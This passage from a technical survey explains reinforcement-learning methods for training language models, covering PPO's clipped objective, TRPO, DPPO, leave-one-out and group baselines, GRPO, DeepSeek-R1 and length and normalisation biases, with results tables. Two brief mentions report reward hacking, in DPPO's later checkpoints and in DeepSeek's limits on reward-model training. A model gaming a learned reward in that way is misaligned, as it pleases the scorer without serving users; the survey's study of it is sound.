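$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio is 1.5. The current policy would pick that token 1.5 times as often, so its advantage counts 1.5 times as much. (The KL penalty also involves a ratio, but its denominator is the reference model.) The objective to maximise is

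$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ \sum_t \rho_t A_t \right]$$

Before the first update every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $L$ is the ordinary actor-critic gradient.

The correction accounts for how often the current policy would pick a token after a given text, but not for how often it would write that text. Small changes in token probabilities compound. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely. The advantages also go out of date, since they measure how well the old policy would have finished the response. $L$ is therefore reliable only when the current policy is close to the old one.

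Nothing in $L$ keeps the policy close to the one that generated the responses. If a token with a probability of 0.001 has a positive advantage, raising its probability to 1 multiplies its term by 1,000, and the evidence for doing so may be a single lucky response. The damage can last, because the policy generates its own next batch. Once it writes the same bad answer to every prompt, all the responses get similar scores and it has little to learn from.

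### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far a step can safely go. They proved that the expected reward is at least $L$ (plus a constant) minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. An update that raises this lower bound cannot make the policy worse. But the penalty in the proof is so large that the steps would be tiny, and checking every situation is impossible. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) therefore limits the average divergence instead:

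$$\max_\theta \; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) \right] \le \delta$$

The set of policies within this limit is the trust region. TRPO uses the curvature of the KL divergence to choose a direction for each step, then shortens the step until the constraint holds. Schulman and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01 in all their experiments, on simulated robots and Atari games. They described a step as taking only slightly more computation than a gradient, but their policies had at most tens of thousands of weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that each step needs several products with a matrix of second derivatives, which can take a lot of computation.

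Qi and colleagues derived a similar guarantee for language models, with a penalty that grows with response length. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a response has $T$ tokens, and no token distribution shifts by more than $D$, the penalty is $2T(T-1)D^2$. For 1,000 tokens and a shift of 0.001, the penalty is about 2, which is the entire range of the reward. The formula helps explain why training can easily go wrong with long responses, but much looser limits than it would allow work in practice.

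### The clipped objective

PPO replaces TRPO's constraint with a change to the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps are enough. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \min\big( \rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t \big) \right]$$

The clip function leaves a ratio unchanged if it is inside the range and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the results for advantages of 1 and −1, with separate cases for ratios below and above the range.

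| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho_t A_t$ | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1, inside | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | raises the token's probability |
| 1 | 1.3, above | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| 1 | 0.7, below | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises it, back toward the range |
| −1 | 0.9, inside | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | lowers the token's probability |
| −1 | 0.7, below | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
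| −1 | 1.3, above | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers it, back toward the range |

The gradient is zero only when the ratio has left the range in the direction that the advantage favours. In those two rows the smaller value is the clipped term, which is constant, so a small change in the weights doesn't affect it. The minimum matters in the third and sixth rows. A token with a positive advantage can still lose probability, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can lower it. If the ratio fell below the range, clipping alone would make the token's gradient zero, but taking the minimum keeps the gradient that raises its probability again.

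*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same rule as a mask. The mask keeps a token's gradient if $|\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon$ or if $A_t(\rho_t - 1) \le 0$, meaning the update would move the ratio toward 1.

Schulman and colleagues scaled the scores on seven simulated robotics tasks so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping averaged 0.76 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, 0.82 with 0.2 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best version with a KL penalty in place of the clip averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because one simulated robot scored far below the random policy.

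### An incentive removed, not a bound

A single update can still change a probability by more than 20%, because the clip only stops rewarding further movement once a ratio is outside the range. In the earlier example with two possible responses, one update with a baseline raised the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.32, a ratio of 1.6. Clipping would not have changed that update, because the ratio was exactly 1 when the optimiser computed the gradient. On the next update, A's term would have zero gradient, so it would not bring the ratio back into the range.

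Engstrom and colleagues measured this on a simulated humanoid and found that the largest ratios in PPO's training batches consistently exceeded $1+\epsilon$. The average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small, but only with well-tuned settings. They suspect that this dependence on the optimiser is one reason PPO is so sensitive to the learning rate.

Engstrom and colleagues also questioned how much of PPO's success comes from the clip. OpenAI's standard implementation used nine techniques that the PPO paper barely described, if at all. These included scaling the rewards, initialising the weights in a particular way, lowering the learning rate during training and capping the size of the gradient. They trained PPO and TRPO with and without such techniques, and PPO with the techniques but no clip. The figures are average rewards.

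| Method | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| PPO without the details | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |
| PPO with details, no clip | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| TRPO with the details | 3050 | 2466 | 1030 |
| TRPO without the details | 2791 | 2043 | 586 |

Adding the details usually made more difference than switching between PPO and TRPO, and PPO did better with the details and no clip than with the clip and no details. This seems to conflict with the score of −0.39 in the original paper. The learning rate probably explains much of the discrepancy. After tuning, the runs without a clip used policy learning rates five to eight times lower than standard PPO's, so on these tasks, taking smaller steps can largely replace clipping.

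Language models seem more prone to collapse when updates are not limited. Qi and colleagues' runs with no limit on the update collapsed even at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

### Details that matter for language models

Several of those nine techniques have no counterpart in RLHF, which starts from a trained network and reads text instead of sensor values. RLHF has implementation details of its own, and Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) documented more than 20 of them in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the two larger models outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. They used the same learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for supervised training, reward modelling and PPO, and repeated the training with four random seeds.

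Dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network, makes two passes over the same text give different probabilities even if the weights haven't changed. The ratios then differ from 1 before the first update, and the estimate of the KL penalty becomes unreliable too. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

Batches contain filler tokens that make all texts equally long, and many developers use the end-of-text token as filler. Software that ignores filler during supervised training then also ignores the real end of each text, and the model may never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate filler token to avoid this. They also read the reward model's score only at the end-of-text token, because its outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative. In one summary, the output was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. This matches the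 fault Yuan and colleagues found when a critic started as a copy of the reward model.

*OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes an open-source training framework, nevertheless recommends starting the critic from the reward model. It also recommends keeping the policy fixed at first while the critic learns, giving the critic a higher learning rate, and normalising rewards and advantages. Keeping the policy fixed at first may make up for the critic's poor starting point. Normalising advantages is the most disputed of these recommendations. It helped Xu and colleagues, but Qi and colleagues found in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that it added noise late in training.

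*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) compared many PPO variants and concluded that limiting the policy's movement was the key to stable training. Its combined recipe, PPO-max, worked on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The limits include the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, so the conclusion is not evidence for the clip alone.

### Rare tokens and likely tokens

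A fixed range of ratios allows larger changes in probability for likely tokens than for rare ones. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 beyond 0.012. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 before the clip took effect, which is impossible, so the clip never limits its increase. A token can also fall from 0.99 to 0.80 without leaving the range, a far larger change than the range allows for the rare token.

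Divergence PPO (DPPO), which Qi and colleagues introduced in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limits the change in probability itself. Its starting point is total variation, half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens. This equals an average over sampled tokens:

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_v \left| \pi_\theta(v) - \pi_{\text{old}}(v) \right| = \frac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[ |\rho(v) - 1| \right]$$

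PPO's test, $|\rho_t - 1| \le \epsilon$, uses only one sample from that average, and for rare tokens a single sample can be far from the average. DPPO keeps PPO's mask but replaces this test with $|\pi_\theta(y_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)| \le \delta$. A second version groups all tokens except the sampled one into a single category, then limits the KL divergence. The table shows how far a token's probability can move before each method stops pushing it further, with PPO's usual $\epsilon$ and the DPPO thresholds that Qi and colleagues used most.

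| Old probability | PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | DPPO, total variation, $\delta = 0.2$ | DPPO, KL, $\delta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 to 0.012 | 0 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 to 1 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.78 to 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

Both versions let the probabilities of rare tokens change much more than PPO does, but only the KL version is clearly stricter with likely tokens. A 20% fall in a probability is never more than 0.2 in absolute terms, so the total-variation version with $\delta = 0.2$ lets every token's probability fall at least as far as PPO does. Since both versions beat the ratio-based baselines, most of the gain probably comes from loosening the limit on rare tokens.

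### The evidence for DPPO

A direct test supports that interpretation. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and removed the clip only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. The model learned considerably faster, and removing both the upper and lower limits for these tokens worked better than removing either alone. Removing only the upper limit brought little gain. Removing only the lower one gave fast early progress, but performance then declined as the policy's choices became too uniform.

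They also listed the tokens that the clip blocked most often in another run. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols and words that begin a step of reasoning, such as "Wait" and "Since". But the lists also include "the" and the comma, and tokens that are common everywhere tend to rank high in a raw count.

To find out what causes collapse, Qi and colleagues started from a method with no limit and added the weakest mask that made it stable. The mask blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability after it had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which were at most 0.5% of updates. PPO's clip would block them too, because a fall of 0.5 puts the ratio at 0.5 or lower. The experiment is good evidence that training needs some limit, but not that it needs DPPO's specific limit.

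In five larger comparisons on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and scored higher on AIME than GRPO with a raised upper limit. GRPO collapsed in one of the five. DPPO's results changed little when $\delta$ varied between 0.10 and 0.20 for total variation, or between 0.05 and 0.15 for KL. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one made no clear difference.

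DPPO also did well with a learned reward. By step 150, the length-adjusted win rate of a 4-billion-parameter model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, had risen from 59.4% to 77.1% with GRPO and to 80.9% with DPPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had climbed from 51 to 70, but its later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which can start sooner when an optimiser raises the reward faster.

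Most of these tests used group-based advantages. The evidence with a critic comes from *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, where PPO collapsed and DPPO stayed stable on a small set of problems. That paper shares three authors with the DPPO paper. A later paper, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, points out that DPPO uses the same threshold at every position, even though a change early in a response affects everything after it.

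*Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) examines whether the sampled token's ratio reliably shows if an update moves the distribution away from the old one. Suppose three possible tokens had probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and now have 0.11, 0.69 and 0.20. Raising the first token's probability counts as moving away, since its ratio is already above 1. But a small gradient step on the model's output scores to raise it would also lower the second token's probability and raise the third's, which brings the distribution closer to the old one. PPO and DPPO could both block such an update once their thresholds were crossed.

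### Settings and the clipped fraction

The usual starting point is still $\epsilon = 0.2$. Some group-based methods change the rule. DAPO raises the upper limit to 1.28, GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, and CISPO caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient. For DPPO, Qi and colleagues used $\delta = 0.15$ or 0.2 with total variation and 0.05 with KL. The default learning rates in verl, a widely used training library, are $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic. Recent language-model runs typically make one pass over each batch, split into four to eight updates, while Engstrom and colleagues' robotics runs made ten passes.

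The clipped fraction is the share of tokens whose gradient the clip sets to zero. Some software instead counts every token outside the range, including those whose gradient still pulls them back, so the definition is worth checking. The fraction has no established normal value. It depends on the learning rate, the number of updates, and how certain the policy is, because a token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2. As a policy becomes more certain, the fraction can fall even if the steps stay the same size.

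Plotting the fraction separately for each update in a batch is more informative. It should be zero at the first update and then rise. A positive value at the first update means that the two sets of probabilities differ before any training on that batch, perhaps because of dropout or a bug. A steep rise suggests that the steps are too large, and a lower learning rate or fewer updates per batch may help. A low fraction doesn't prove that training is safe, because very few updates caused the collapse in Qi and colleagues' test. The largest fall in any token's probability is a better way to detect such updates. Zheng and colleagues recommend also tracking response length, KL divergence from the supervised model and perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the policy. They found these more informative about stability than the reward or the losses.

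If developers make only one update per batch, every ratio is 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient. The clip and its setting $\epsilon$ then have no effect, and PPO becomes a plain actor-critic method. Only the learning rate, the cap on the gradient's size and any KL penalty restrain the policy. The clip can still have an effect if the ratios start away from 1, either because the responses came from older weights or because the generation and training software compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

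## Replacing the critic with a group of answers

PPO's clip works the same way wherever the advantages come from, so developers can keep it and still drop the critic. Before the first token, the critic estimates the policy's average reward on the prompt. Sampling several responses and averaging their scores estimates the same quantity directly. If two of eight attempts at a problem are correct, the average score is 0.25, and training can compare each attempt's score with that average.

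The average needs no training, and it reflects the current policy because it always comes from fresh responses. But it is noisy in a small group. If the true success rate is 0.25, the average of eight attempts has a standard error of 0.15. The average also provides no values for partly written responses.

### Leaving one response out

The plain group average has a small flaw as a baseline. It includes the score of the response under evaluation, and a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on that response. Leave-one-out REINFORCE (RLOO) therefore averages only the other responses. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

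$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

In the example, if a response is correct, one of the other seven is also correct, so its baseline is 1/7 and its advantage is 0.86. If a response is incorrect, two of the other seven are correct, so its baseline is 2/7 and its advantage is −0.29. Subtracting the plain average $\bar r$ instead would give advantages of 0.75 and −0.25.

Lambert shows that the two versions differ only by a constant factor. If $S$ is the sum of all the rewards, then

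$$r_i - \frac{S - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G r_i - S}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1} \left( r_i - \bar r \right)$$

With eight responses the factor is 8/7, and $0.75 \times 8/7 = 0.86$. Including a response's own score thus makes the average update one-eighth smaller without changing its direction, and a slightly higher learning rate can offset the reduction.

### How much of PPO does a language model need?

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that language models mostly don't have the training instability that PPO addresses. Reinforcement learning on robots and games usually starts from a random policy, where noisy gradients and large steps can ruin training. A language model has already been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so it puts most of the probability on a few tokens at each step. Its gradients should therefore be fairly steady, and reducing their noise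 further isn't worth the added bias.

"Back to Basics" (Ahmadian et al., 2024) first varied $\lambda$ in PPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was highest with $\lambda = 1$ and fell with each lower value tested (0.95, 0.5 and 0). The paper then switched off clipping for both the policy and the critic. Training went at least as well without it, and clipping had affected less than 5% of each batch on average. Finally, the paper treated the whole response as a single action, since the reward model scores only complete responses, and dropped the critic.

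The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers over the datasets' reference answers. The method in the fourth row keeps the critic as a baseline but uses $\lambda = 1$ and no clipping.

| Method | Baseline | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses | other responses | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 responses | other response | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
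| REINFORCE | average of past rewards | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient | critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | critic | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | none | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The third and fourth rows are nearly equal on Pythia, so a learned baseline for every token was no better there than a running average of past rewards. RLOO did better than both, though it needs two or four responses per prompt. It also beat RAFT, which samples a group of responses and does supervised training on only the best one. With four responses, RLOO led by 0.8 to 4.7 points. RAFT uses the scores only to pick the best response, and its reward fell much further than RLOO's when Ahmadian and colleagues added strong random noise to the scores.

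The gap between RLOO and PPO probably overstates PPO's weakness. In the Llama dialogue test, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 61 for RLOO with four responses and 104 for DPO. That looks more like a failed run than the normal result of using a critic. Ahmadian and colleagues also relied on GPT-4's judgments without checking them against human judgments.

Ahmadian and colleagues' finding about clipping doesn't extend to every kind of training either. In their runs, the policy changed slowly from one batch to the next, so the ratios rarely left the clipping range and clipping had little effect. But Qi and colleagues' reasoning models collapsed without a limit on the update.

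### Baselines that need only one sampled response

ReMax gets its baseline from a single extra response. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, sample one response normally and generate a second one greedily, by taking the most likely token at every step. The advantage is the difference between the two scores:

$$A = r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{greedy}})$$

ReMax's greedy response doesn't depend on the sampled one, so the baseline adds no bias. But the baseline may be far from the average reward of sampled responses, which adds noise. For example, if the greedy response scores 0.9 and sampled responses average 0.6, the average advantage is −0.3. ReMax also doesn't train on the greedy response, whereas RLOO trains on every response it generates.

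*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the average reward over the whole batch, often a thousand or more responses to different prompts, and divides by the batch's standard deviation. The baseline is therefore the same for easy and hard prompts. Suppose the batch average is 0.5 and the policy solves an easy problem 90% of the time. Before the division, a correct answer to that problem gets +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. The average squared advantage is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for a baseline of 0.9, so the updates are noisier.

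This drawback seems to matter little for general requests. Hu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts with a learned reward and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt. With four responses per prompt, GRPO scored 46.8 and RLOO scored 44.6. ReMax scored 45.1.

For harder tasks, Hu and colleagues recommend a variant that samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and then normalises over the batch. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition mathematics problems with Python, this variant averaged 24.1% on five competitions, compared with 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

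The REINFORCE++ paper also includes a test of overfitting, in which models were trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and then tested on AIME 2025. GRPO solved 95% of the training problems but none of the new ones, while REINFORCE++ solved 71% and 2.5%. This evidence is less convincing because 2.5% of a 30-problem exam is less than one problem.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) combines a group baseline with PPO's clip. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to avoid training a critic about as large as the policy. They also doubted that a critic could become accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. A group of answers seemed a natural replacement because reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

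GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this advantage. With $T_i$ tokens in response $i$, the objective to maximise is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{T_i} \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \Big( \min\big( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i \big) - \beta\, d_{i,t} \Big) \right]$$

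Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability ratio, as in PPO, and $d_{i,t}$ is the k3 estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token. Shao and colleagues put this penalty in the loss to avoid complicating the advantages.

With two correct answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The three ways of computing advantages compare as follows.

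| Method | Each of the 2 correct answers | Each of the 6 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's average | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In each row, the eight advantages sum to zero, apart from rounding. Software that divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ in the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54 for GRPO. RLOO's factor of 8/7 is the same for every prompt, but GRPO's factor depends on the results. It is 2.3 here and would be 3.0 with only one correct answer. GRPO therefore gives some prompts more weight than others, a bias that several later methods remove.

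Suppose a token in one of the correct answers had a probability of 0.5 under both the reference model and the policy that sampled it, and earlier updates on the same batch have raised it to 0.65. The ratio is now 1.3, so with $\epsilon = 0.2$ the clip removes the upward push. The penalty still applies because it is outside the minimum. With $\beta = 0.04$, it pushes the token's log-probability down with a strength of $0.04 \times (1 - 0.5/0.65) \approx 0.009$, before averaging over tokens and responses. The upward push in the first update was 1.73, so the penalty is a very weak restraint on a single token.

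Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 responses per question and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on a Chinese benchmark outside the training data. They made only one update per batch, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect.

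Later projects vary the method. *SimuAgent* (2026), which trained a model to build engineering simulations, used eight responses per prompt with $\beta = 0.04$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. For mathematics with tools, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) kept the clip but left out the KL penalty.

### How DeepSeek-R1 spread the method

GRPO became widely known in January 2025 through *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. The reward came from rules that checked the final answer and the format. Each update used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The responses grew much longer as the model learned to check its work and try other approaches.

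R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. Two of the stages were rounds of GRPO, and the scores after each stage show what those rounds added.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | 1. Supervised training on a small set of readable solutions | 2. GRPO on reasoning | 3. Supervised training on broader data | 4. GRPO on reasoning and general requests (R1) |
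|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces, programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval, precise instructions | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, general requests | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

The first round mainly improved reasoning. The second round also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, and its largest gain was on general requests. DeepSeek used those reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

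DeepSeek used a very loose clip in the first round, with $\epsilon = 10$. The probability ratio can't fall below zero, so this clip affects only tokens with a positive advantage, and it stops reinforcing them once they are more than eleven times as likely as before. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, a lower value cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one could make training unstable. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that the usual clip restricts rare tokens too much.

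DeepSeek argues against using a critic because models often revise earlier steps in a long solution, which makes the final result hard to predict from the first part. In its direct comparison on MATH, however, GRPO's advantage depended on PPO's settings. With a model that uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the default $\lambda = 0.95$ but came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. R1's gains show that GRPO works at a very large scale, but PPO might have produced similar gains with the same model, questions and amount of computation.

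*Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. By March 2026, *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, described PPO as the previously dominant approach and noted that recent work favoured methods without a critic.

### The costs of using a group

The first drawback is that every token of a response gets the same advantage, as in plain REINFORCE, so an unnecessary step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Shao and colleagues also tried a version in which a second kind of reward model scores each reasoning step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This lets advantages differ within a response, but it requires a model that can score unfinished solutions.

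If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ responses with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$.

| Success rate | 4 responses | 8 responses | 16 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
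| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Groups are therefore most useful on problems of medium difficulty, and much of the computation spent on very easy or very hard ones is wasted. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups that contain at least one correct and one incorrect answer. With a critic, the model could still learn something from the other groups. If the critic predicts a success rate of 0.9 and all eight answers are correct, each answer gets an advantage of about 0.1 at the first token.

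Finally, each prompt requires several responses, so R1-Zero's 512 responses per update covered only 32 questions. Dropping the critic does save memory and computation, but some tasks don't allow repeated attempts, such as those scored through live interactions with users. Hu and colleagues recommend the single-response version of REINFORCE++ when several scores for one prompt are hard to get, or when a wide variety of prompts matters more than a precise baseline.

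## Correcting the biases of group-based methods

GRPO replaces the critic and also specifies how to scale the advantages, how to average over tokens, which prompts to train on and where to clip. Researchers have found faults in all of these choices, and most of GRPO's named successors correct only one or two of them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes each variant as "GRPO, with one or two axes swapped".

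### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is smallest when almost all the responses succeed or almost all fail, so dividing by it enlarges the updates most for very easy and very hard prompts. The table shows this effect for groups of 16 responses with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Correct responses | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct, before and after dividing | Advantage if wrong, before and after dividing | Multiplier |
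|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.94, 3.87 | −0.06, −0.26 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50, 1.00 | −0.50, −1.00 | 2.0 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.06, 0.26 | −0.94, −3.87 | 4.1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Without the division, the policy gradient raises the average success rate $p$. With large groups, dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ amounts to maximising $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%. A developer might want this extra weight on hard prompts, but easy prompts get it too. If all 16 answers to an easy prompt are correct and the verifier marks one wrong, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87.

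*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed removing the division by the group's standard deviation. The resulting method, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group's average. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that this makes the gradients noisier. Another fix is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which scales every prompt by the same factor.

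The benefit of not dividing by the group's standard deviation depends on the data. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard mathematics problems. On the easy set, the standard deviation of the rewards soon became very small, and training was more stable without the division. On the hard set, the standard deviation stayed high and the division made little difference. For models without earlier fine-tuning, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's. Instability caused by the division would appear in the logs as gradients that grow while the spread of rewards within groups shrinks.

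### Averaging by response or by token

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response, then over the responses. Every response therefore has the same total weight, and each token has less weight in a long response than in a short one. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token is weighted by −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, long wrong answers lose probability more slowly than short ones, while short correct answers gain it faster than long ones.

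Dr. GRPO corrects the length bias by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, instead of each response's own length. Liu and colleagues tested both of their changes together on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Responses got longer at first with both methods. They kept growing with GRPO even after the reward had nearly levelled off, but stopped growing with Dr. GRPO. On the test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same.

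Some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses may have come from averaging the loss over each response's length, though many researchers took it as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Separate length curves for correct and incorrect responses are more informative than a chart of average length, which can't separate useful reasoning from this bias. The warning sign is wrong answers that keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

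PPO implementations can have the same fault. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source ones, including those in OpenRLHF and verl, and all five divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

DAPO uses a third option, which is to average over all tokens at once. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses of 100 and 300 tokens, with advantages of 1, and two wrong ones of 400 and 1,200 tokens, with advantages of −1. The table gives the push on each token in ten-thousandths, then the totals. The last row shows the method from *Balanced Aggregation* (2026), which averages over tokens separately for positive and negative advantages.

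| Averaging | Correct, 100 tokens | Correct, 300 tokens | Wrong, 400 tokens | Wrong, 1,200 tokens | Total up | Total down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By response (GRPO) | +25 | +8.3 | −6.3 | −2.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By token (DAPO) | +5 | +5 | −5 | −5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| By token within each sign | +12.5 | +12.5 | −3.1 | −3.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Averaging by token gives every token equal weight, but here the downward pushes add up to four times the upward ones. *EviRover* (2026) argues against token averaging for agents, whose runs vary greatly in length. A few very long failures can dominate an update, and lowering the probability of their tokens shifts that probability to alternatives that may be no better. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that token averaging could become unstable late in training when a batch contained many long failures.

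Dr. GRPO's pushes have the same proportions as those in the second row, and its average update is correct, so the imbalance isn't a bias in the strict sense. But it makes single updates noisier, which may matter more in practice. *Agent Lightning v1.0* averages over the tokens of each complete run and then over runs. This is GRPO's original rule applied to whole runs, so it should again penalize long failures too lightly.

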